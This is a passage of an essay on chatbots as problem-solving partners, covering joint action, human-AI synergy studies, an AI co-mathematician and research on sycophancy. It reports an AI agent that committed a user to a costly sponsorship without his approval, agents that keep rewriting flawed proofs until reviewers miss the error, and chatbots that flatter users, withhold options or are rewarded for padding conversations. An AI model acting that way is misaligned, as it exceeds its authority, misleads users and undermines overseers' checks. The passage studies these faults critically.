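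This describes the division of work well, but the case for calling the work joint action is weaker. Rejecting Davidson's and Searle's reasons for excluding machines does not show that any machine can take part. Strasser and Wilby also give some weight to interactions that strike the human participant as shared, but people readily attribute minds to fluent chatbots. They agree with Bratman that collaborators must both intend the end. In their example, two people making hollandaise sauce are not truly collaborating if one does it at gunpoint, though Bratman thinks a coerced partner can sometimes take part in a shared activity. Defenders of the middle position therefore still have to explain what it is for a chatbot to have an end, even a minimal one.

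### When the plans come apart

The consequences of wrongly assuming that the chatbot shares her plan may matter more for the user. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) uses Bratman's conditions to analyse legal liability for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over several steps. Yao argues that these systems create a "functional illusion" of shared cooperative activity by adjusting to feedback, dividing the user's goal into steps, and keeping track of earlier turns. Users may then check the system's work less, as they might with a competent partner, although it has no shared intention or commitment.

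One of Yao's cases comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. A man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking opportunity, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay that, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. In Yao's view, the man had authorised the goal, but the sponsorship was never part of a shared plan for reaching it.

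Yao proposes that developers build safeguards that correspond to Bratman's conditions. An agent should describe any high-risk action and get the user's confirmation before it acts, so that her plan includes the step. It should show its sources and uncertainty, so that the relevant information is open to both parties. During long tasks, it should check that its work still matches her goal. The developer or operator should also keep records that can show a court where the agent's plan and the user's diverged. For example, if a chatbot with access to the user's accounts looks for a cheaper electricity tariff, it should show her the terms before it signs a two-year contract.

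Yao doesn't need to show that the user believes in a partnership, because a user who had always regarded the chatbot as a tool could still object to the contract. Yao attributes the list of conditions to Bratman's 1992 theory, but it leaves out the commitment to mutual support. Keeping track of a conversation is also not the interdependence that Bratman requires, since a notebook preserves earlier entries too. The safeguards are still useful because they can make the chatbot's actions more likely to fit the user's plan, even if the chatbot has no intentions.

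### The company in the conversation

The chatbot's plan can also differ from the user's because a company has shaped it. This doesn't automatically prevent them from working together. On Bratman's account, people can join in an activity for different reasons, and in Gilbert's *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, they can have personal goals contrary to the collective one. An electrician wants to be paid and his customer would rather pay less, but they can still find a wiring fault together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, however, that an activity may no longer count as shared if someone takes part in order to manipulate the other person.

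The electrician has his own commercial motives and talks to the customer himself. The company behind a chatbot is a third party that influences the replies without taking part in the conversation. It chooses what training rewards, writes the chatbot's standing instructions, and decides how the product makes money.

Suppose the user's electricity supplier runs the chatbot and has instructed it never to mention competitors' prices. The user asks how to lower her bill. The chatbot suggests heating her water for fewer hours and moving to a cheaper night tariff. Both suggestions may be true and relevant, but the chatbot has left out any option that would lose the supplier a customer. She wants to lower her bill, while the chatbot's replies serve the narrower aim of lowering it without her switching supplier.

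Profit from longer use can also lead a company to reward useless questions, which is harder to notice. In the earlier example of a reward for the whole conversation, the reward subtracted 0.1 points for each turn, and the chatbot averaged 0.4 for guessing immediately and 0.7 for asking one useful question first. A second question that added nothing would reduce this to 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If the company earns money from each turn and the reward adds 0.1 instead, the guess scores 0.6, asking the useful question first scores 1.1, and adding the useless question raises the score to 1.2.

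Both rewards encourage useful questions, so the user can't tell from a useful question which reward shaped the chatbot. The rewards differ only on unnecessary questions, and even one of those could be an honest mistake. Flattery might keep her in the conversation just as well. Not every company has an incentive to prolong the conversation. A company that sells advertising may earn more when she stays longer, but one that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind each extra reply and gains mainly if she renews.

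Bratman's requirement of openness gives a rough guide to what a partner would have to disclose. A traveller doesn't have to explain why he likes Boston, but he should mention that he earns a commission on the hotel he recommends. A chatbot's user doesn't need to know the company's every motive, but she does need to know about aims that affect which options she sees or how long the work takes. These include restrictions on what the chatbot may recommend, payments for recommendations, and any reward for prolonging the conversation.

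The supplier's chatbot could say at the start that it compares only the supplier's own tariffs. In Grice's terms, it would be openly opting out instead of quietly withholding information. It can report such a restriction because its instructions are part of its input. Its input may not show what its training rewarded, so the company would have to disclose that itself. Disclosing the restriction would not give the user the competitors' prices, but she would know to look for them elsewhere.

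## What chatbots contribute to solving a problem

Even if a company discloses everything about its chatbot's aims, the chatbot helps solve a problem only if it adds something to the work. Jeremy Roschelle and Stephanie Teasley argued in 1995 that partners work on a problem by building a joint problem space, which is a shared account of the goal, the current state of the problem, the available moves, and how these are connected. They based this on pairs of students who shared a computer simulation of moving objects. The students built their shared account by talking, and they repaired it when they noticed that their individual accounts differed.

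When the user and the chatbot work on the bill, the goal is to explain the extra €60. The present state includes the amounts on the two bills and the fridge's 36 kWh. One move that serves the goal is to read the kilowatt-hours off both bills, because those figures help tell a change in consumption from a change in price.

A participant can improve this account in at least four ways. The first is to frame the problem, which means settling what it is about. "Why am I paying more?" is a broader frame than "Is it the fridge?" because it also covers the tariff. The second is to propose a possible answer or a next step, such as looking at the water heater. The third is to check what is already in the account, as when the chatbot works out that the fridge can't explain the whole rise. The fourth is to notice that someone posed the problem wrongly, so that no answer to it would help.

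The bill could be a problem of this last kind. The user has been comparing the two amounts as if they covered equal periods. Suppose the first bill covers 24 days and the second 42. Then €80 and €140 both come to €3.33 a day, and nothing in her home need have changed. The kilowatt-hours alone would not have revealed this. The second bill shows more of them, so she would have gone to check the water heater. Someone has to ask about the dates, because she didn't mention them in her question.

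Most tests of chatbots measure how well they propose and check solutions. Whoever writes the answer key has already framed the problem and tried to make sure it has an answer.

### Lethe's hypotheses

H. D. Lethe's *Some hypotheses on how chatbots work in problem-solving-driven conversations* gives a reason to doubt that chatbots could contribute as much as people do. Lethe describes human thinking as metaphorical problem propagation, which suggests that a person moves a problem into a setting she knows better, works on it there, and applies what she finds to the original problem. For example, a homeowner who suspects a leaking pipe closes every tap and watches the water meter. If the user thinks of electricity as water, she may switch off every appliance to see whether the electricity meter still counts.

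Lethe claims that language models' training texts only partly imitate such thinking, and concludes that neither a basic chatbot nor a better language model can match a human thinking partner.

The claim about texts is plausible, at least for mathematics. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) points out that published mathematics consists almost entirely of polished proofs and usually leaves out the guesses, counterexamples and revisions that led to them. A model trained only on journals would have seen few failed attempts.

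But this is not enough to support the conclusion. A model that only got better at imitating the same texts would still leave out what they leave out. However, training on problems with checkable answers can reinforce useful steps that nobody wrote down, and chatbots can also use tools. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that slogans such as "just autocomplete" describe real features of these systems but present them as the whole. Lin makes the same criticism of descriptions of the systems as emerging agents or early forms of mind. Lethe's argument may apply to a model that has only learned to continue text, but it may apply much less well to a system with further training and tools.

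A chatbot could match a human partner by thinking as people do or by contributing as much as people do. Lethe's account of metaphor bears mainly on whether chatbots think as people do. A chatbot that produced equally good analogies in some other way would still contribute as much, and only tests can show whether any chatbot does.

In *Enactive Problem Solving and Chatbot Architectures*, Viale and Gallagher defend an enactive view of problem-solving, which treats thinking as closely tied to acting in one's surroundings. They also consider how this view applies to therapeutic chatbots. On this view, the chatbot doesn't deal with the meter as the user does, because she can walk over to it and flip the switches. But the chatbot can suggest that she do so, and she can report what happens. The pair therefore includes someone who can act in the home, if solving the problem requires that.

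### Looking for a better problem

If Lethe is right about metaphor, chatbots should be particularly weak at framing, because a new frame often comes from treating one thing as another. Researchers have paid less attention to framing problems than to finding answers. *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates* (Sabbah and Li, 2025) calls problem-finding an essential but underexamined part of innovation in organisations.

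In *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models help designers find new ways to frame a problem. Their example is an office whose employees complain about slow lifts. Faster lifts would be unsafe, but a designer who treats the problem as a frustrating wait can improve the waiting area instead.

The researchers went online to recruit people with design experience and gave each of them one of three problems. In one, an office has grown so much that its staff can no longer agree on where to have lunch together. Participants had to write frames in a fixed form, stating what other problem they were treating theirs as and where solutions might then lie. One participant treated choosing a lunch spot as the problem of turning group decisions into a game.

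Of the 280 people in the analysis, 62 worked alone and 218 used GPT-4o. Some of the GPT-4o users received finished frames from the model, some went through a nine-step reframing process with it, and the rest chatted with it freely. Fifteen participants who understood reframing well then rated the frames for novelty and usefulness, without knowing which method had produced each one.

The ratings showed no statistically significant difference between frames from people who had worked alone and those from people who had used the model, however they had used it. The users still gave the model average scores of 61 to 65 out of 100 for supporting their creative work, which the scale's developers count as good. But 93 of them reported difficulty building on its ideas, most often because the ideas weren't novel. One designer working on the lunch problem felt that the model didn't understand why the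 shared lunches mattered, and that it wouldn't have recognized on its own that they had to stay casual.

Shin and colleagues conclude that language models have no benefit in reframing, which is a stronger claim than the one in their title. They had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a smaller one. Fifteen raters each rated 36 frames, which makes 540 ratings, or about two per frame. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than ten minutes on the task, which may have removed people who used the model to save time. They tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may do better.

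The paper also reports that using the model widened the gap between experienced and inexperienced designers. Among those who used it, people who did well on a short quiz about reframing produced frames that were 12.5% more novel than the others' frames. Among those who worked alone, the difference was not significant, but only 18 people in that group had done well on the quiz, compared with 61 of those who used the model, so a gap of the same size would have been harder to detect. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that people need some skill to make good use of a model's frames, though the idea is plausible. Novices may also be misled by a chatbot that simply agrees with them.

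The experiment also didn't include frames that the model had produced without a designer, so it can't show whether the model's ideas were poor or the participants used good ones badly.

### Alone and together

Separating these explanations takes three scores, for the person alone (*P*ₕ), the AI system alone (*P*ₐ) and the two together (*P*ₕₐ). They give two different measures of success:

augmentation = *P*ₕₐ − *P*ₕ

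synergy = *P*ₕₐ − max(*P*ₕ, *P*ₐ)

Augmentation is the improvement in a person's performance when they use the system, while synergy is the pair's improvement over whichever of the two performs better alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives two examples of how much these measures can differ.

| Task | Person alone | System alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
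|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |

People gained more from the system with the hotel reviews, but they would have done even better by leaving the decision to it. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, a person and a system together did 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to gain when the person was better at the task than the system, and to lose when the system was better. This may be because the stronger party is also better at judging when to accept the other's answer.

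This evidence is now old, and much of it isn't about conversation. In many of the experiments, a system recommended an answer and the person accepted or rejected it, so the two had little chance to build a shared account of the problem. Tasks that involved creating something had better results than tasks that involved making a decision, but they made up only about a tenth of the comparisons.

Chatbots may help people less in conversation than the models' performance alone would suggest. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical situations and asked what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. When given the full descriptions directly, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases on average, but people who talked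 with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. These people also chose the right kind of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, compared with 56.3% for the models alone. On both measures, they did no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked.

The models could solve most of these problems when given the full descriptions, but users working with them usually didn't. Users often left out details that the models needed, which hurt understanding much as spreading facts over many turns does. When a chatbot did mention a relevant condition, users did not always include it in their answers. Too little of the user's information about the symptoms and the chatbot's medical knowledge became part of their shared understanding. The models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions, but a higher score on the full descriptions wouldn't show that it did.

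*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) reports a more favourable result. It uses data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, both alone and with a model. GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, raised them by 23. Despite the paper's title, these figures measure augmentation in the sense above, because they compare the pair with the person alone.

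The two researchers also separately estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and with a model, and found that the two abilities were distinct. People whose messages showed more awareness of what the model knew or needed did better with it, but not when they worked alone. Since some people are better than others at working with a model, a model's score isn't enough to predict how much a particular user will gain from it. GPT-4o is a far stronger solver than Llama 3.1 8B, but the difference between the two models' effects was modest, which suggests the same.

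These experiments count correct answers, but a user may want more than that. Su, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Comparing the Impact of Pedagogy-Informed Custom and General-Purpose GAI Chatbots*, compare chatbots that students use to work on science problems. They are concerned that general chatbots often supply ready-made answers, which may lead students to let the chatbot think for them. A measure of augmentation counts a student who copies a correct answer as a success, although she may be no better prepared for the next problem.

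### A mathematician and a flawed proof

In research, the answer isn't known in advance, and finding the right question is often part of the work. Google's AI co-mathematician shows what a chatbot interface can contribute to research when it is backed by more than a single model. The user talks with a coordinating agent, which assigns other agents to search the literature, write programs, attempt proofs and review one another's drafts.

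Zheng and colleagues illustrate its use with a variant of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. A user wants to prove upper limits on the size of such shapes. The coordinator first replies that the classic version is already solved, then asks which of the two open variants the user means and whether any new limit would do or only the best possible one. It drafts goals, the user rewords them, and work starts only after the user approves them. When the search proves too slow, the coordinator describes the failure and asks the user for a better idea. With its agreed goals and record of what has failed, the exchange comes close to a joint problem space in written form.

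The system's developers produced this example as a demonstration, but mathematicians have also used the system for their own research. Marc Lackenby gave it an open problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of problems in group theory. A group can be described by some generators and a list of relations they satisfy. The problem is whether every finite group has a finite description in which removing any one relation makes the group infinite.

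The system set up one line of work to prove the claim and another to disprove it. It first produced a proof that it marked as incorrect because a reviewing agent had found a gap. Lackenby saw that the flawed proof contained a very clever strategy and realised that he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof, which shows that the answer to the problem is yes. Lackenby generalised it, added examples and sent it back for a final review, which found two minor faults.

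The system proposed the strategy and found the gap, and Lackenby fixed the gap and extended the result. Earlier, an agent had found two descriptions with a dispensable relation, but recognised that this did not refute the claim, because the same groups could have other descriptions without one.

Another mathematician, Gergely Bérczi, asked about a conjecture on a sequence of coefficients. The system's calculations showed that the conjecture as he had stated it was false for *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 but seemed to hold for larger *n*, so it looked for a proof of the corrected version. This is a small example of a system noticing that a problem was wrongly posed, which Lethe's conclusion might lead readers not to expect. However, the system found the error by computing the first few cases, which did not require seeing the problem as a different one. Human reviewers were still examining the resulting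 proofs when the paper appeared.

These are selected successes, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that other users found the system less effective. They also describe two ways its internal reviews fail. An agent that can't repair an argument may keep rewriting it until the reviewers no longer detect the error. Or the agents may never agree, and invent more and more of the reasoning as they repeatedly reject and revise it. They add that current models are far worse than people at judging what to do when work runs into an unforeseen difficulty.

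### When the system works alone

The same system took the FrontierMath test, in which nobody could help it. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) is an essay by a mathematician who wrote problems for Tier 4, the hardest level. It says the aim was to invent problems that a professional might work on or pass to a collaborator, an advanced postdoc or an extremely gifted graduate student. Each problem has a definite final answer, so nobody has to check a proof.

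The AI co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems, or 48%, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on. For this test, the developers removed the opening conversation and the option of asking the user for help. The improvement therefore came from parallel attempts, reviews, tools and extra computing, not from working with a user. The score was a record in May 2026, but in September QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4 and that Epoch AI had declared the level saturated.

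If Lethe means that language models can't solve problems that a mathematician would hand to a collaborator, these results are strong evidence against the claim. They are much weaker evidence about whether models can help frame a problem, because the test problems come fully stated. A research collaborator might well reply that the question is the wrong one, but FrontierMath gives no credit for that answer.

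*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test that leaves more of the framing open. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The two papers' authors then graded the output. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question.

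Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question in their own way may judge other approaches harshly. Working without a partner, the agents couldn't replace the researchers on these questions, but someone who gave them direction might have found their engineering very useful. Lackenby's case combined human direction with an AI's work, on a problem that was already precisely stated.

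When a person and a chatbot solve a problem together, people may disagree about who contributed what. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's statement that its chatbot Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude began with a joint problem space that other people had largely filled. It may still have added an important step, but "helped to discover" leaves unclear whether Claude chose the question, proposed the answer or checked it, and the credit due to each side depends on which of these it did.

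### A strong solver or a partner

Being good at solving problems clearly improves some of a chatbot's contributions. Lackenby needed the system's proof strategy before he could fill the gap in it, and a chatbot that got its arithmetic wrong would be little help with the bill. But the medical experiment shows that this ability can carry over poorly to work with a user.

Lackenby could contribute because he saw the system's failed attempt and the reviewer's objection to it. A system that showed only finished proofs would have hidden the one thing he was able to improve, though it might have looked like a stronger solver. A partner in this sense has to share its unfinished and rejected ideas in a form the other party can use, and change course when the other party does. The AI co-mathematician did both in this case, whether or not it shared Lackenby's aim or could answer for its claims. It also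 needed a user who could recognise a good idea in a bad proof, and Lackenby thought the system worked best for people who know the area.

Some people who bring a problem to a chatbot don't need a partner. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that when a system is much better than its user at a well-defined decision, the user's involvement may make the outcome worse. If the user with the electricity bill just wants to know what 200 kWh cost at €0.38 each, she needs only the correct answer, €76.

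A strong solver that accepted her question about the higher bill as she put it could work through the fridge, the heater and the tariff without an error and still miss the 42 days. Lethe's claim that no better language model could match a human partner is true only if such a model could never learn to ask about the dates. The results above don't support this claim, since existing chatbots can ask questions like that. The results do show that a chatbot's high scores on problems someone else has posed are no evidence that it will ask about the dates. The user, who has the bills, may also notice the dates herself, and the chatbot then has to drop a diagnosis that was correct for the figures she gave it.

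## When a chatbot should disagree and when it should give way

When the user mentions that her second bill covers 42 days, the chatbot should drop its diagnosis of the water heater, because there is no longer an increase to explain. It should not drop the diagnosis just because she says for the third time that she is sure it's the fridge. Giving way to repetition would be sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user beyond what the evidence supports.

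A partner's agreement is informative only if the partner might have disagreed. Suppose the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the fridge is the cause. She expects the chatbot to agree with her in 90% of cases where she is right and 20% of cases where she is wrong. If it agrees, she should become 82% confident. But if the chatbot actually agrees with every theory, its agreement is not evidence, and she should have stayed at 50%.

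*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) develops this point in a formal model. A user tells a chatbot her hypothesis and asks for more evidence, and the chatbot picks examples that would be likely if the hypothesis were true. If she takes them for a fair sample, each one makes her more confident, although she learns nothing new about the world from any of them. This can happen even if she isn't biased towards her own theory, because she is wrong about how the chatbot chooses its examples. A list of ten real households whose fridges ran up their bills could mislead her in this way even if every statement in it were true.

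A chatbot that objected to every theory would be just as uninformative. Sometimes it should give way, most obviously by withdrawing a claim when the user supplies a new fact or finds a mistake in the argument. It should also give way on questions that are hers to decide. If she would rather pay a plumber €90 than spend her weekend reading the meter, the chatbot can tell her that the diagnosis is uncertain, but it has no reason to keep arguing and can accept her decision without agreeing with her theory.

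### How far to move

Bayes' rule says how much a new piece of information should change a belief. Let *F* be the theory that the fridge caused the rise, and *E* the new information:

P(*F* | *E*) = P(*E* | *F*) P(*F*) / [P(*E* | *F*) P(*F*) + P(*E* | not *F*) P(not *F*)]

Suppose the chatbot gives the fridge theory a probability of 10%. A normal fridge would explain only 18% of the increase, so this one would have to be faulty. The user then insists that it is the fridge. If users insist on their theory in 90% of cases where it is true and 60% of cases where it is false, the new probability is

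0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%.

Her insistence is weak evidence that she is right. People are somewhat more likely to insist when they are right, but most people who are wrong insist too.

Now suppose that she connects the fridge to a plug-in meter instead, and it shows about 6.7 kWh in a day, or 200 kWh in a month. Such a reading is 95% likely if the fridge is to blame and 1% likely if it isn't. Starting again from 10%, the probability becomes

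0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.095 / 0.104 ≈ 91%.

The two results differ because the reading is 95 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, and the insistence only 1.5 times as likely. Repeating the claim should add almost nothing, since someone who has insisted once will probably insist again whether or not she is right. A chatbot that counted each repetition as new evidence would raise the theory's probability from 10% to 56% after six repetitions.

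Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but the chatbot can still use the rule by asking how much more likely the user would be to raise her objection if she were right than if she were wrong. It can also take her theory seriously without believing it. Testing the fridge with a plug-in meter for a day is easy, so the chatbot can suggest doing that first while still saying that the heater is the more likely cause.

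### How training rewards agreement

Researchers have documented sycophancy in language models since 2022. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) review the early work, which found that sycophancy often increased with model size and after training on human preferences. They also explain mathematically how such training can make it worse.

The process starts with the ratings. Suppose that in 60% of comparisons, raters prefer a reply that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it. They may find the agreeable reply more pleasant, or fail to notice that it is wrong.

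The model that learns to predict these ratings gives each reply a score, the reward. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters prefer an agreeing reply with score *r*ₐ to a correcting reply with score *r*꜀ is

P(agreeing reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*꜀)).

A 60% preference corresponds to a difference of about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 1.5.

When developers then adjust the chatbot towards high scores, a penalty keeps it close to the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of a reply *y* to a message *x* is proportional to

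*p*₀(*y* | *x*) × e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*)),

where *p*₀ is its original probability and β measures how strongly the training pushes towards high scores. If all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. A model that agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time would do so 27% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 5. A mild preference among raters can therefore turn a model that usually corrects people into one that usually agrees with them.

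The result also depends on how often the model agreed to begin with. At β = 5, a model that agreed 1% of the time would end up agreeing only 7% of the time. Shapira and colleagues stress that this step amplifies a bias in the reward but does not create it. When the reward comes from a correct check, such as a test that a program must pass, a model gets no reward for agreeing with a false claim. In their experiments, agreement often received a higher reward, and the models' behaviour drifted in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

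In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company describes what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update reached all users on Friday, 25 April. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

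The update had added a reward for users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its test scores were generally good and users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and decided to go ahead. It later called that decision wrong and said it would add such tests.

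This is OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake, and the company did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up reward. But the account fits the mathematics. It also explains why the trial with users was a poor safeguard, since the trial measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like sycophantic ones.

### Debugging with an agreeable chatbot

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested whether users notice that a chatbot agrees too readily, particularly when its advice doesn't work. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to improve two programs, one that predicted whether people had high incomes and one that predicted the quality of wines. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. In the income data, for example, one group outnumbered the other ten to one, and the program didn't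 correct for this.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model, which had the solutions, first inferred what the student seemed to misunderstand and passed this on to the chatbot. The researchers instructed one chatbot to support the student's beliefs. The other had no such instruction and tended to correct mistakes. Each student wrote down some hypotheses about the errors, worked with one chatbot on one program for 10 to 15 minutes, and later used the other chatbot on the other program. Nobody told the students that the chatbots differed.

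With the corrective chatbot, the students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement in the programs' F1 score, which measures how well a program finds the right cases without too many false alarms. With the agreeable chatbot, they achieved 5%, which was not significantly different from no improvement.

The students also rated 12 statements about each task before and after using the chatbot, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The corrective chatbot moved their confidence towards the truth, especially where they had started out wrong, while the agreeable one produced no significant change. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so the effect was mainly on how firmly the students held their beliefs. The effect was smaller among students who often used chatbots.

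Students expressed misconceptions and relied on advice at similar rates with both chatbots. But relying on unhelpful advice took up 47% of their work with the agreeable chatbot and 3% with the corrective one. One student asked the agreeable chatbot a question based on a misconception, received irrelevant code, and spent several turns trying to make it run. The student said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

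Half the students noticed no difference between the chatbots. Another five noticed a difference but attributed it to something else, such as formatting or tone, and only seven described anything related to sycophancy. The students rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness and reliability, but rated the corrective one higher for suggesting alternatives. One student blamed their own uninformed questions for the agreeable chatbot's poor results. Correction failed with another student, who rejected the corrective chatbot's accurate warning about a program and then rated that chatbot as unreliable.

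Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their chatbots may exaggerate the difference sycophancy makes in ordinary use. The corrective chatbot received hints from a model that had the solutions, and the researchers encouraged students to begin with their own theories, which gave the agreeable chatbot more to agree with. The agreeable chatbot also gave less accurate answers when a question contained a misconception, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its wrong advice from that of its encouragement. Fifteen minutes is also little time to notice a chatbot's habits. The experiment still shows that users can lose most of the benefit of a chatbot's help without noticing why.

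### When there is no answer key

Most early tests of sycophancy used questions with known answers. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to personal advice, where there may be no correct answer. They defined social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much, using the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person tries to maintain in front of others.

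One way of doing this is to accept how the user has framed a problem. In one of their examples, someone who was nearly hit by a car while longboarding asks how to become more fearless. A sycophantic reply gives tips for losing the fear, while a better one points out that the fear may be useful. Eight models from 2025 or earlier accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies to open questions, while people did so in 60%. A chatbot that does this would help the user compare her two bills without asking whether they cover the same number of days.

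Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, then studied how such replies affect people. They first tested 11 models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged someone to be in the wrong in a dispute, the models still sided with that person 51% of the time.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked with the approving chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those who talked with the disapproving one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The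 effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

Participants also rated the replies of the chatbot that approved of them as better, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't weaken the effect on their judgment. A colder, more machine-like tone didn't change that effect either.

These experiments compare approval with disapproval, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference arose because the approving chatbot made people too sure of themselves and how much because the disapproving one made them less sure. The third experiment also had no independent verdict on who had been right in each real conflict, and some participants may have been right to think that they had nothing to apologise for.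 The results do show that the reply changed people's judgment of a conflict they knew far better than the chatbot did.

### What current models do under pressure

Newer models differ greatly in how often they give way, and the differences depend on how the user objects. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They gave each model a short moral story and the verdict it had already reached, added one line of pushback from the user, and asked for the verdict again. Because a model may change its answer anyway, they also ran each conversation without the pushback and took the difference between the two rates of change as the effect of the user's line.

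Some of the user's lines stated the opposite opinion, while others disputed the verdict without offering another. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without the line. When the user mildly disputed the verdict, the increase was 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was smaller with the stated opinion (13 points) than with the mild dispute (22 points). Across the ten models in the main comparison, how a model ranked by its response to stated opinions was almost unrelated to how it ranked by its response to disputes. The lines did not shift Opus 5's verdicts, even on the stories where its own answers varied.

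The format of the question also mattered. When the models had to answer yes or no, pressure made them more likely to answer "no", both when asked if the action had been wrong and when asked if it had been acceptable. Those answers are opposite verdicts on the action, so a "no" after pushback isn't necessarily a considered disagreement.

Changing a verdict on a moral story isn't clearly a mistake, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. Under pressure, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any working. If we measured only how often models changed their answers, both would count as giving way, although only the first did what a partner in an inquiry should do.

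Nine of the models ran without visible reasoning, and all received the messages through a developer interface (API), so the results may not match what people see in an app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) examines the difference between API and app responses and notes that companies commonly tune consumer products for warmth and rapport.

### The opposite fault

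A developer could make a chatbot less sycophantic by making it less willing to change any answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, investigated whether this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions and a claim that contradicted the model's own answer. The claim came either from the user or from a source they described as reliable, such as an expert, a textbook or a search tool. The model's answer was right in half the cases and the claim in the other half.

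| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the reliable source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |

A good partner should respond far more to evidence, such as the meter reading, than to a user's insistence, so the gap between the two columns should be large. It is 20 points for Sonnet 5 and only 6 for Opus 5. Opus 5 looks much better than Sonnet 5 in the first column, but it resisted users' unsupported claims largely because it resisted claims in general.

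This doesn't prove that Opus 5 was too stubborn, because how much a model should change its answer also depends on how sure it already was. A model with very strong grounds for its answer may be right to keep it even when a textbook disagrees. To account for this, Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with itself, before and after applying measures against sycophancy. Instructions not to defer to the user made the models defer less to the user, but also accept reliable sources less, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. The two declines were closely correlated (0.87 among the four leading models they tested).

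In each of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers then found 1,000 parameters, out of billions, that supported giving way to users, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on reading, factual knowledge and programming. But they also became less likely to accept correct information from experts and tools. About a third of the 1,000 parameters also appeared in a separate search for those that support updating on reliable sources.

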